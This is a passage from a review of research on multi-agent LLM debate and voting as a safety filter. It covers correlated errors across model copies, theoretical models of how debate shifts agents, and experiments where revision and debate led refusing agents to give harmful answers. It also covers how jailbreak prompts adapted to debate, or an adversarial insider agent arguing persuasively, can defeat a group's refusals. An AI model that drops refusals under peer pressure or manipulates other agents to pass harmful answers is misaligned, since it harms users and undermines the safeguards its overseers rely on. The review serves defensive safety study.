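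Actual models fall well short of this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters should be right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent voters would be expected to do this on fewer than one. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, and some items divided those annotators, so a few of the models' "errors" may be defensible, though that can't explain why all nine made the same ones.

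### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of a model have the same weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how likely each next word is. The copies share the same training examples of refusal and the same gaps in what they refuse, so a jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on the next, even if their instructions differ.

Let $m(x)$ be the chance that a copy misses a particular harmful request $x$. Even if three copies sample their words independently, the veto rule's miss rate is the average of $m(x)^3$ over requests, which is at least as large as the cube of the average. Suppose all three copies always miss the same 20% of requests and never miss the rest. Each copy's miss rate is the same as in the earlier example, but the veto rule also misses 20%, because the second and third copies never catch anything the first missed.

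An attacker makes this worse by choosing $x$. Someone who keeps rewriting a prompt until a single copy complies 95% of the time will get past three copies, any of which can veto, 86% of the time. Average miss rates on ordinary requests are therefore poor estimates of how often a determined user will succeed.

Li and Hai measured how similar copies are by assuming that each vote depends on whether a hidden score crosses a cut-off, then estimating the correlation between voters' scores. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking a majority of three such samples lowered the loss by only 0.001. For open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

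They also derive a limit on what numbers can achieve. If agents have accuracy $p$ and their hidden scores have correlation $\rho$, the error of a majority does not shrink below

$$\varepsilon^{\infty} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that miss 20% of harmful requests, an unlimited majority would still miss about 14% at a correlation of 0.6 and about 18% at 0.84.

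Another way to express the loss is as a number of effective votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average of $N$ votes, each correct with probability $p$, when their correctness has average pairwise correlation $\rho$:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

A group of $n_{\text{eff}} = N / (1 + (N-1)\rho)$ independent votes would have the same variance. Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to pick the better of two answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on a general test set and 0.60 on a safety set, so the three models were worth about 1.4 independent votes on each. Both correlations are higher than the 0.5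 in the invented example with half the draws shared, so that example is not too pessimistic, even for strong models from three companies. On the safety set, the majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, while the three models averaged 71%. With only 300 pairs, that gap could be noise, but there is no sign that voting improved accuracy.

Using better models doesn't seem to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give a third. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between models that were both accurate.

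Some evidence suggests that copies of a model can be useful if they work from different material. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three ways, with different examples and context, to identify which speakers at council meetings were members of the public. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote was 87.7% accurate, better than any single method. As expected from the decision rules, requiring two methods to agree gave the fewest false identifications, while accepting an identification from either one missed the fewest members of the public. Changing the form of the question is less dependable. Hossain and colleagues asked each of five small models both to choose between two answers and to rate each answer. On one test set, the two versions of a model shared fewer errors than different models did, and on another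 they shared more. Giving copies different personas probably changes less than varying the material or the form of the question, since the agents still read the same text and answer the same question.

Li and Hai point out that if errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, a unanimous vote to approve may be a sign of a bad case. For example, three copies of a model might occasionally disagree about an innocent question on household chemicals but all approve a well-made jailbreak.

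### What discussion does to independent votes

Agents in a debate read one another's answers, so their errors will not stay independent, even if they started that way. In return, good arguments may spread among the agents. Three theoretical accounts differ on how agents respond to what they read, and none includes an attacker.

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, assume that a model first infers a hidden concept $\theta$ from the text in front of it, roughly an idea of what the question is about, and then answers from that concept alone. The chance that an agent gives reply $z$ to question $x$ after reading $n$ earlier replies $z_1, \dots, z_n$ is then proportional to

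$$\sum_{\theta} P(z \mid \theta)\, P(x \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

The product at the end represents the influence of the other replies. Each reply multiplies the weight of the concepts that fit it, as though it were independent evidence, even if all the replies came from copies with the same blind spot. Suppose an agent alone puts the odds at 4 to 1 that a request seeks help with a crime rather than research for a novel, and that a compliant reply is three times as likely if the request is for a novel. After two compliant replies, the odds are 4 to 9, and the agent now favours the novel.

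Estornell and Liu prove that when many identical agents debate, the concept they favour stops changing between rounds, and that with enough similar replies, the next answer depends only on the concept those replies share. They also prove that the more agents share a misconception, the lower the average correctness at the end of the debate. The first two results concern limits as the number of agents or replies grows, while real debates usually have three to ten agents. But in an experiment with 11 planted replies, models became more likely to repeat an answer as more of the replies contained it. Following the majority does little harm where the majority is usually right, and debate among six copies of a model still usually improved accuracy on their four test sets, for example from 0.80 to 0.84 for GPT-3.5 on yes-or-no questions.

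In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) reach a more neutral conclusion from a different assumption. They assume that each agent gives every possible answer a positive weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After reading the group's answers, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer. This rule is Bayesian updating for beliefs that follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities.

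If three identical agents face a harmful request, each with weight 3 on refusing and 1 on complying, each refuses with probability 0.75. Each agent then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each answer. On average 2.25 of the answers are refusals, so the expected chance of refusing in the next round is still $(3 + 2.25)/(4 + 3) = 0.75$. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever its neighbours' average belief equals its own. This condition holds in every round for identical agents that all read one another.

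However, the average doesn't show that discussion can make the group's decision worse. After one round, the three agents have read the same answers and moved the same way. In this example, a majority refuses the request 84.4% of the time before any discussion and 82.8% after one round. The veto rule's miss rate rises from 1.6% to 2.5%. Under these assumptions, a developer would do better to count the votes without any discussion.

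Choi and colleagues found mostly the same thing. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% over seven benchmarks, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a majority vote without discussion 76.9%. The order was the same with Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark closest to safety, which involved judging which replies people preferred, reveals little because every method scored between 44% and 54%. Giving the agents personas put debate ahead of voting on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, but voting won on mathematics, 93.7% to 89.0%.

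The model's weakest assumption is that agents count answers and ignore arguments. A refusal with an excellent reason therefore adds no more weight than one with no reason, which rules out the main benefit that debate is supposed to have. Choi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed nearly flat over the rounds, which suggests that the assumption is fair for small models on such questions, though stronger models may use arguments better.

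They also break the martingale by making any agent that has once given the right answer keep it, which raised the Qwen average after five rounds from 0.71 to 0.83. A live system has no answer key, but a safety filter could lock in every refusal instead. That would amount to a veto rule applied over all rounds, and would lead to over-refusals.

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to align. Let $m_t$ be the group's average position at round $t$, from −1 (all allow) to +1 (all refuse). Apart from random noise, which is larger in small groups, it changes by

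$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left[\frac{\lambda \bar{z}\, m_t + h + \gamma/2}{T}\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the agents' tendency to conform, $\bar{z}$ is the number of other agents each one reads, $h$ is the pull of the correct answer, and $\gamma$ is the strength of a bias, in this case towards +1. $T$ is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. The mathematical model assumes two options, identical agents with short memories, and no expert roles.

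The group's behaviour changes when $\lambda\bar{z}/T$ passes 1. Suppose $(h + \gamma/2)/T$ is 0.05, a slight lean towards refusing, and the group starts evenly divided. About 55% of agents end up refusing if $\lambda\bar{z}/T$ is 0.5, and about 94% if it is 1.5. At 1.5, an equally slight lean towards compliance would make the group almost always comply. In groups of realistic size, the change is gradual but in the same direction.

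Okawa found this pattern in tasks without a right answer, such as choosing between two symbols, where any consensus must reflect bias. It also appeared when groups of models chose investments or compared chatbot answers. Below a temperature of about 0.5, the groups settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds. This is a problem for a filter, because a developer may want a low temperature so that the same request gets the same verdict each time. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek weakened the consensus but did not remove it. Conformity also varied greatly between models. When Okawa fitted the equation to their behaviour on a gender-stereotype task, DeepSeek had the strongest tendency to conform, while the GPT models tended slightly to go against the group.

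These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Choi and colleagues' agents respond to the group in proportion to its votes, so on average nothing changes. Okawa's agents respond more than proportionally above the threshold, as do Estornell and Liu's when many replies agree, so a small initial lead grows. In that case, debate should help with requests that most agents would have refused anyway and hurt with those that fool most of them at the start, as a jailbreak is meant to do. Du and colleagues described their agents as "agreeable", which suggests that they also respond more than proportionally.

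### A controlled comparison of decision rules

Most researchers who compare debate systems change several features at once. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) changed only the decision rule and kept the models, personas and tasks fixed. Three agents with different expert personas, all running on Llama 3, discussed each question. Under three consensus rules, the discussion continued until more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed on one solution. Under four voting rules, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted by choosing one solution, ranking the solutions, approving as many as they liked, or dividing 25 points among them.

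The tasks tested knowledge and reasoning, not refusal. With the 8-billion-parameter model, consensus scored 2.8 percentage points higher than voting on knowledge questions on average, while voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning. The reasoning gap depends heavily on the task. Voting averaged 54.8% on murder mysteries, compared with 28.4% for consensus, but the two were nearly equal on questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning, at 58.6% and 58.4%.

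The strictness of the consensus rule made little difference on most tasks. But the comparison was limited because, with three agents, "more than 66%" means either two or all three, depending on rounding, so it can't be a separate rule. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything. A filter that asked each agent only whether it could accept a draft might have the same problem.

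Kaesberg and colleagues then varied the size and length of the debate on the everyday reasoning questions. Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds. Making every agent draft its own answer before reading anyone else's added 3.3 points, and letting agents see one another's solutions from the previous round, but no other discussion, added 7.4. Both changes made the final answers less alike. This fits the theory that much of debate's benefit comes from independent first opinions, although one set of questions and one small model are weak evidence.

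Their closest test to refusal was a reading task in which the passage didn't answer some of the questions, so the correct response was to decline. Voting did better overall, but consensus did better on the unanswerable questions, especially when the rule for consensus was stricter. If all the agents must agree before the system answers, any one of them can block an answer, which may make the system more cautious. However, nobody wrote those questions to persuade the agents to answer, as someone writing a jailbreak would.

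## Do models that revise one another's answers become safer?

Choi and colleagues' theory predicts that discussion leaves an agent's chance of refusing unchanged on average, while Okawa's predicts that a group can amplify its initial leaning. Three teams have measured what happens when agents rewrite their answers to harmful requests after reading one another's. They used plain requests or existing jailbreaks, not attacks designed for debate.

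### Safe and unsafe partners

Chern and colleagues had pairs of agents answer each prompt, then debate and revise their answers over two rounds. The 100 prompts were opening messages from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke Anthropic's models. Some agents had instructions to be harmless, others had no such instructions, and a third group had a prompt that made harmful answers more likely, to simulate a jailbroken model. A classifier scored each answer from 0 (inoffensive) to 1 (offensive).

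| Agent | Partner | Score before | Score after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat, harmless | Uncensored Llama-2, harmful | 0.279 | 0.358 |
| Uncensored Llama-2, harmful | Llama-2 chat, harmless | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| GPT-3.5, harmless | Curie, harmful | 0.199 | 0.171 |
| Curie, harmful | GPT-3.5, harmless | 0.782 | 0.577 |
| Davinci, neutral | Davinci, harmful | 0.198 | 0.671 |
| Davinci, harmful | Davinci, neutral | 0.672 | 0.826 |

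Curie and Davinci are early OpenAI models with little safety training. The uncensored Llama-2 is a version that a developer retrained to remove its refusals.

A harmless partner clearly helped the harmful agents. When the uncensored Llama-2 revised its answers alone, its toxicity fell only to 0.527. But its partner became more toxic, and the partner's first answer was less toxic than anything either agent wrote after the debate. An operator who knew which agent was safe would have done better to send that first answer without a debate. Debate is therefore mainly useful when the operator doesn't know which agent is safe.

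Neither agent in the Davinci pair was instructed to be harmless. After two rounds, the neutral agent was as toxic as the harmful one had been at the start, and the harmful one had become even more toxic.

These scores are rough. The classifier detects offensive language, so a courteous explanation of how to steal card details could get a low score. Its F1 score on labelled messages was 0.746, compared with 0.475 for a widely used commercial alternative. A Davinci agent with harmless instructions scored 0.405 in the solo test but about 0.22 in the debate test before it had read anything from its partner, so differences of that size can evidently arise without any debate. All of the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, though later studies replicated both effects.

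### Revision without a safety instruction

Yang and colleagues asked whether debate is a better use of computation than letting one model revise its own work. They allowed up to 16 answers per prompt. A single agent could write one answer and revise it 15 times, or two agents could each answer in eight rounds, four agents in four rounds, or eight agents in two rounds.

The agents' instructions were to be helpful, comment on the earlier answers and then update their own, with no mention of safety. One of the agents also served as judge and picked a response by "majority and adequacy". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the responses.

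The harmful requests came from two sets. One was the 37 prompts that Zeng and colleagues had assembled, mostly from testing by OpenAI and Anthropic. The other was MultiJail, a multilingual set; the experiment used its first 50 prompts in English and first 50 in Korean.

With Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, revision raised the attack success rate above that of a single first answer on every set. This happened both when the model revised alone and when copies of it debated, though the increase was smaller in the debates.

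Yang and colleagues counted how often answers switched between safe and unsafe from one round to the next. When the model revised alone, safe answers became unsafe almost twice as often as unsafe ones became safe. In debates among four copies of the model, the two kinds of switch were closer in number for most agents.

In one transcript, two copies of the model refused a request for instructions on hotwiring a car. In the second round, one of them called the earlier response accurate and valuable, offered a "slight update", and explained how to do it. Neither copy had argued for complying. The instruction to improve an answer seems to have been enough to cause the change, because the most obvious way to make a refusal more helpful is to answer the question.

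This suggests that much of the danger comes from revision itself, and that reading other agents' refusals reduces it somewhat, though not reliably. For two prompts, the 3B debate ended in a harmful answer even though every agent had refused at first.

Models that revise their own answers have done better than models that debate on questions with a correct answer. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Qwen2.5-7B got 66.7% of a set of hard knowledge questions right when each corrected its own work, and 60.7% when they debated. Debate does better on harmful requests, presumably because a fuller answer is better on a test of knowledge but worse when the request is harmful.

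Debate among copies raised attack success for the versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and lowered it only for the 14-billion version. The first round explains most of the difference. For most prompts, all or all but one of the 14-billion agents refused in that round, so the judge had plenty of refusals to choose from. This advantage comes from drawing several first answers, and a vote without discussion might have provided it too. Discussion could still do damage at this size, as in one case where a single harmful first answer was enough for the attack to succeed.

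The main set has only 37 prompts, so each one accounts for 2.7 percentage points, and some of the differences between model sizes may depend on two or three prompts. The finding that revision without safety guidance is risky looks more reliable, because it appeared on both prompt sets and for most model sizes.

### Copies, mixed families and personas

Yang and colleagues formed mixed groups from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which come from three companies. The attack success rate of these groups usually moved towards that of their safest member. Over successive rounds, the pair of Qwen and Llama became safer than either model alone.

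The same mixtures did not help in mathematics, where a group's accuracy ended up near an average of its members'. Yang and colleagues explain that the weaker models could rarely solve a mathematics problem that the strongest one got wrong. On harmful requests, the less safe models quite often refused when the safest had complied, and the safest then tended to refuse too. For example, when a user asked which tools would cut down a stop sign, Llama, the safer model overall, listed some and Qwen declined. Llama declined in the next round.

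So a mixed group needs members that fail on different requests and that switch to refusing more readily than they switch away from it. Yang and colleagues' groups had both properties. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) found that honest mixed groups also beat copies of one model at mathematics in all three of its settings, so the benefit of mixing may depend less on the type of task than Yang and colleagues' results suggest.

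Debate improves safety when the group is safer than its safest member. If the group only matches that member, an operator who knows which model it is could run it alone, which costs far less. Debate may still be a useful safeguard when the operator doesn't know which model is safest for a given kind of request, or prefers another model for ordinary work.

Mixing different sizes of Qwen2.5 helped less reliably. Attacks succeeded more often against groups of the smaller versions than against a single first answer, though less often than against self-revision. Pairing the 7B and 14B versions sometimes did better than the 14B version alone. These models share a developer and much of their training, which may explain why they gained less than models from different companies.

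The appendix also covers a debate between two copies of Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in persona. One copy, Ethical, was told to judge every answer for safety and refuse if necessary. The other, Helper, was told to behave like a loyal butler and satisfy the user even in borderline cases. Attack success stayed low throughout the debate.

The Ethical persona is itself a safety instruction, which the agents in the main experiment did not have, so this result doesn't show that any variety of personas protects a group. A debate between two Ethical agents would test whether the disagreement adds any protection, but Yang and colleagues don't describe one.

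One result suggests that the exchange between agents mattered. When the Ethical agent revised its own answers alone, attack success rose despite its instructions. Those instructions told it to check *other agents'* responses for safety, so it may have applied the check only when it had another agent's response to read. If so, a developer might get some of the same benefit by telling a single agent to check its own draft for safety.

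Two further checks make the main results more credible. Changing which model in a mixed group served as judge made little difference. Moving the grader's cut-off for a harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7 didn't change the trends, because nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1.

### Debate with a critic, a questioner or a memory

Asad and colleagues presented RedDebate in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It has three formats, each lasting three rounds:

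- In peer debate, three different models debate without special roles.
- In the devil-and-angel format, one model answers. A devil agent then rejects the answer whatever it contains, and an angel agent defends it.
- In the Socratic format, three models debate as peers and a further agent puts one probing question to them after each round except the last.

The debaters' instructions call for accurate, thorough and persuasive answers without mentioning harm, whereas the Socratic agent's instructions mention harm and suggest asking whether "bad actors" could misuse a proposal.

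Asad and colleagues ran each format with two groups of small open models on HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests. They defined the error rate as the share of unsafe answers among those given by all debaters across all rounds.

| Method | Mistral, Llama, Phi | Gemma, Qwen, R1 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no revision | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Each model revises alone | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Peer debate | 28.8% | 34.7% |
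| Devil and angel | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Socratic debate | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Each model criticises itself by written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Socratic debate with written lessons | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| Socratic debate with fine-tuning | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Socratic debate with both | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Socratic debate with guardrails | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Every debate format did better than a single answer, and the Socratic format did best among those without a memory. On CoSafe, a set of conversations in which the harm is less direct, the Socratic format cut the error rate from 7.4% to 4.5% in the first group and from 8.1% to 5.8% in the second.

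Peer debate is the format closest to Yang and colleagues' experiment, and it improved on solitary revision by only two to four points on HarmBench. In the first group, most of that gain came from the weakest member, Mistral, whose error rate was 58.5% for a single answer and 37.2% in peer debate. Llama's rate only fell from 21.9% to 21.3%, so a user would still have been safer with Llama alone than with an answer picked at random from the debate.

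The error rate includes the agents' first answers, written before they read one another's, so it understates how safe the final answers were. In a separate test with the first group, the rate was 36.8% with one round and 28.9% with three. It was slightly higher with four rounds, at 29.6%, and lower with five, at 26.4%.

The Socratic agent in the main experiment was GPT-4o-mini, so the other models may have improved only because a better-aligned model was guiding them. Asad and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small Llama model. Between the first round and the third, Gemma's error rate still fell from 34.2% to 9.4% and Qwen's from 41.6% to 14.9%, while R1's fell only from 66.8% to 57.9%. This makes guidance from a better-aligned model a less likely explanation. But the Llama model had the same instructions to ask about misuse, so the Socratic results are better evidence that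 raising the subject of harm makes models safer than that debate itself does.

The results for self-criticism support the same conclusion. Each model worked alone and revised its answer against rules people had written in advance. On HarmBench, this did better than every debate without a memory, by a wide margin in the second group. It did worse than Socratic debate on CoSafe, at 8.1% and 11.2%, perhaps because general rules are harder to apply when the harm is spread over a conversation.

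Asad and colleagues also tested whether debate helps only because it produces more answers. They sampled five answers separately from each model in the second group for each HarmBench prompt. On average, 42.7% were unsafe, so extra samples alone did not make the answers safer. All five of a model's answers were unsafe on 29.7% of prompts, compared with the fewer than 2% expected if errors at these rates were independent. Because copies of a model share errors, even a perfect selector choosing among the five answers would only have matched Socratic debate.

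### When debate makes a safe model unsafe

Many answers became less safe, though the averages don't show it. In the first group, Llama and Phi often began with a short refusal and then gave unsafe answers as the debate continued. In one transcript, an agent declined to help break into a computer system, read two detailed answers from its peers, thanked them for a "solid foundation" and then proposed its own method.

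The debaters' instructions to avoid answers that were too brief or incomplete may have encouraged this, because a refusal is usually both. The devil-and-angel format produced the most switches from safe to unsafe answers, probably because the devil attacks a refusal as readily as a harmful answer.

Asad and colleagues count these switches as a success in one respect, because they reveal weaknesses that a single question would not. That is fair if the debate is meant to test models before release, but the same switches would be failures if the debate were used to answer users.

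How well a model follows the discussion also matters. Asad and colleagues replaced Llama with its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The base version's error rate rose from 33.8% in the first round to 43.3% in the second, then fell to 38.8% in the third. It mostly did not use what the other models wrote.

### What the memory adds

RedDebate's largest gains came from its memory. Whenever a debate contains an unsafe answer, another model reads the whole exchange and writes short rules for avoiding the mistake. The system can store these rules as text and add the five most relevant to each new prompt. It can also fine-tune the debaters on the rules, adjusting the models' weights with a little extra training, or turn the rules into guardrails, programs that reject a request resembling an earlier failure before it reaches the debaters.

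Guardrails gave the lowest error rates on HarmBench, but they work by filtering requests, so this result is weak evidence of whether agents improve one another's answers. The guardrail software also produced technical errors in place of 25% of Phi's HarmBench responses and 21.5% of Gemma's, and Asad and colleagues left these out of the error rates.

The written lessons seem more interesting because they also reduced errors on new test sets. Asad and colleagues gave Qwen the lessons from HarmBench and tested it on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts. Its error rate fell from 41.5% to 6.5% in a single round without discussion. On Aegis-2, a broader safety test, it fell from 6.23% to 1.20%.

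A developer could thus run debates in advance, keep the lessons, and serve users with one model. But the debates may not be necessary. The same feedback model could write lessons from mistakes that models make when answering alone, and comparing how well the two sets of lessons work would show what the debate contributes.

### How far to trust the grader

Asad and colleagues used Llama Guard to label answers and compared its labels with people's on 315 answers from HarmBench debates. The two matched 87% of the time. Llama Guard's precision, the share of answers it put in a class that belonged there, was 90%. Its recall, the share of answers in that class that it found, was 94%.

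Together, these numbers imply that roughly four fifths of the answers belonged to the class that the researchers treated as positive. That class was presumably "safe", since most answers in these debates were safe. If so, Llama Guard passed roughly 40% of the answers that people considered unsafe, despite the reassuring numbers. The figure is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

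The comparisons between methods would still be valid if the grader missed the same share of unsafe answers for each method. But it may miss more after debate, because debate tends to make agents add warnings and mention educational purposes, which could make harmful passages harder to spot. In the same check, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people 81% of the time, somewhat less often than Llama Guard did. Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, but with a different grading prompt.

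### Why the studies disagree

Yang and colleagues found that self-revision made models less safe, and Asad and colleagues found that it made them safer. Part of the explanation may be where the models started. Suppose that in each round a fraction $a$ of unsafe answers become safe and a fraction $b$ of safe answers become unsafe. If $u_t$ is the unsafe share in round $t$, then

$$u_{t+1} = (1-a)\,u_t + b\,(1-u_t)$$

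and over many rounds the share approaches $b/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, that is 25%. A model that starts with 50% unsafe answers improves to 40% after one round, while one that starts with 10% gets worse and reaches 16%. The same habits of revision can therefore look like a defence in one study and a weakness in another.

Mistral had many unsafe answers to correct and improved greatly in peer debate, while Llama had fewer and barely changed. In Chern and colleagues' pairs of Llama-2 models, the harmful agent improved and the harmless one got worse until their scores were close.

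It can't be the whole story, because $a$ and $b$ depend on the models and their instructions. Asad and colleagues ran a peer debate among three much larger models from 2025, and all of them started lower than most of the small models and still improved:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (685B) | 28.3% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

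For these models, $b$ must have been very small. This is probably the most encouraging result for answer-revising debate, since the agents had no safety instruction and no memory. But Asad and colleagues don't report comparable figures for the three models revising alone, so the improvement may come mostly from reconsidering the answer, with little contribution from the other agents.

Safety instructions explain another part of the disagreement. The Ethical persona and the Socratic agent both raised harm explicitly, and rates of unsafe answers were low or falling where they were used. Neither Yang and colleagues' main experiment nor Chern and colleagues' Davinci pair included such instructions.

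Yang and colleagues found that mixed groups of models do better than groups of copies. RedDebate's results are consistent with that finding, but all of its peer groups combined different models, so it doesn't test whether copies would have failed.

The studies also differ in whose answers they count. Yang and colleagues scored only the response that the judge picked, while Asad and colleagues scored every debater. This difference matters when one agent nearly always refuses. In another experiment, Asad and colleagues put GPT-OSS-20B, whose error rate was about 1%, in a peer debate with Grok-3-mini and the small R1. Grok-3-mini's error rate fell from 45% to 30.2% and R1's from 44.8% to 37.0%, both still far above GPT-OSS-20B's. If a judge had always chosen GPT-OSS-20B's refusal and only that answer had been scored, the same debate would have looked almost perfectly safe.

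None of the three studies includes a model released in 2026, and nobody seems to have used such models to repeat their comparisons of how copies of one model, mixed groups and models revising alone handle harmful requests. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) still finds a danger in debate. When the documents that the models consult contain hidden hazards, majority pressure and confident or seemingly authoritative agents can lead a judge to adopt unsafe policies that the same models reject when working alone.

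## Does refusal by consensus hold under attack?

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody was trying to defeat the debate itself. An attacker who knows about the debate can write prompts aimed at the whole group or place an agent in it. An attacker who controls how the agents present themselves can also make a bad argument look popular or authoritative.

### A hostile user

*Amplified Vulnerabilities* (Qi, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested four published debate frameworks against hostile users. The attacker knows the agents' roles and how the debate proceeds, but can't see or change anything inside the system.

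- **Multi-Persona:** an "angel" argues for a position and a "devil" against it. A judge picks an answer or asks for another round.
- **Exchange of Thoughts:** one agent analyses the details, another offers creative ideas, and a third merges their work.
- **ChatEval:** a member of the general public answers, a critic looks for weaknesses, and a scientist writes the final answer.
- **AgentVerse:** the system chooses critics to suit the task. A solver proposes an answer, the critics refine it, and an evaluator writes the final version.

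Each debate lasted at most three rounds and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or DeepSeek-V3. The harmful requests came from HarmBench and from Do Not Answer, a set of questions that a model should decline. GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

If $s(r)$ is the grade of a reply $r$, $r_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s reply in round $t$, and $\hat r$ is the final answer, then the three scores are

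$$\text{harm during the debate} = \max_{i,t}\, s(r_i(t))$$

$$\text{harm in the final answer} = s(\hat r)$$

$$\text{spread} = \Pr\bigl(s(\hat r) \ge 3 \;\big|\; \max_{i,t}\, s(r_i(t)) \ge 3\bigr)$$

Spread is therefore how often a debate with at least one clearly harmful reply ends in a harmful answer. The table gives averages over the four models and both sets of unmodified requests.

| System | Harm during the debate | Harm in the final answer | Spread |
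|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.22 | 1.22 | – |
| Exchange of Thoughts | 2.66 | 1.59 | 35% |
| ChatEval | 2.44 | 1.61 | 36% |
| Multi-Persona | 3.43 | 2.20 | 49% |
| AgentVerse | 3.40 | 2.62 | 65% |

Qi and colleagues compare the single agent's 1.22 with the first column, which exaggerates the difference. That column gives the score of the most harmful of up to about nine replies, which would usually be higher than a single reply's score even if debate had no effect. Comparing final answers is fairer, and the single agent's answer was still less harmful than the debate's in all 32 combinations of model, framework and request set, though sometimes only slightly. For GPT-4o on HarmBench, for example, the single agent scored 1.00 and ChatEval 1.10.

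Prompts that Qi and colleagues adapted to the debate format raised harm further in all four frameworks.

They offer two explanations for the results on unmodified requests: role-playing weakens each model's safety training, and the exchange between agents then amplifies the harm. Most of the debating agents were already more harmful than the single agent in the first round, which supports the first explanation. The evidence for the second is weaker. Scores usually rose from round to round, but debates could stop early, so the later averages include only those still running. If debates that refuse tend to end sooner, the average would rise even if no agent became more harmful.

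Testing a single agent with one of the debate personas would have helped separate these explanations. The single agent in the experiment had only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the comparison mixes the effect of the persona with the effect of discussion. This may be why debate did worse here than in Liu and colleagues' test on jailbreak prompts, where it slightly reduced attack success.

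Qi and colleagues also conclude that models that are less safe alone produce less safe debates, but the link looks weak on the plain HarmBench requests. GPT-3.5 scored 1.00 alone and GPT-4 scored 1.04, while their debates averaged 1.91 and 1.38. A developer who tests a model alone may therefore learn little about how it behaves when given a persona and two debate partners.

These results come from frameworks built to solve tasks or evaluate text, so none of them measures a debate filter. They are more relevant to a developer who adopts such a framework to improve answers and assumes that extra agents also make it safer. Qi and colleagues suggest adding agents dedicated to safety or writing stronger constraints into the personas, but they didn't test either.

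### What an insider's vote is worth

An insider can vote as well as argue, and how much its vote matters depends on the decision rule. In the earlier hypothetical example, each of three agents independently missed 20% of harmful requests and refused 5% of harmless ones. Suppose an insider replaces one of them. It might always vote to allow if it wants to get harmful answers through, or always vote to refuse if it wants to make the service useless.

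| Rule | Misses, all honest | Misses, insider allows | Over-refusals, all honest | Over-refusals, insider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0.8% | 4% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 36% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| Unanimity to refuse | 48.8% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

The veto rule gives the best protection against an insider who wants harmful answers, since either honest agent can still block the request. But it also lets the insider shut down the service by vetoing every request. If refusal must be unanimous, one insider can let every request through.

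These figures assume that the honest agents ignore what the insider says. Under a veto rule, an insider who wants a harmful answer has to persuade every objecting agent to give in, but if a judge decides, the insider only has to convince the judge.

### An insider who persuades

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that one adversarial agent making coherent, confident but misleading arguments could lower a group's accuracy by 10–40% and raise agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, adding rounds or writing simple defences into the prompts did not reliably help. Choosing the best of several drafts and looking up documents, which normally improve answers, could strengthen the attack by making its flawed arguments more credible.

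Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained an insider to sway a group of debating agents. It had records of the group's past debates and knew the honest agents' instructions, but it couldn't see their internal states and could influence them only through its messages and declared answers.

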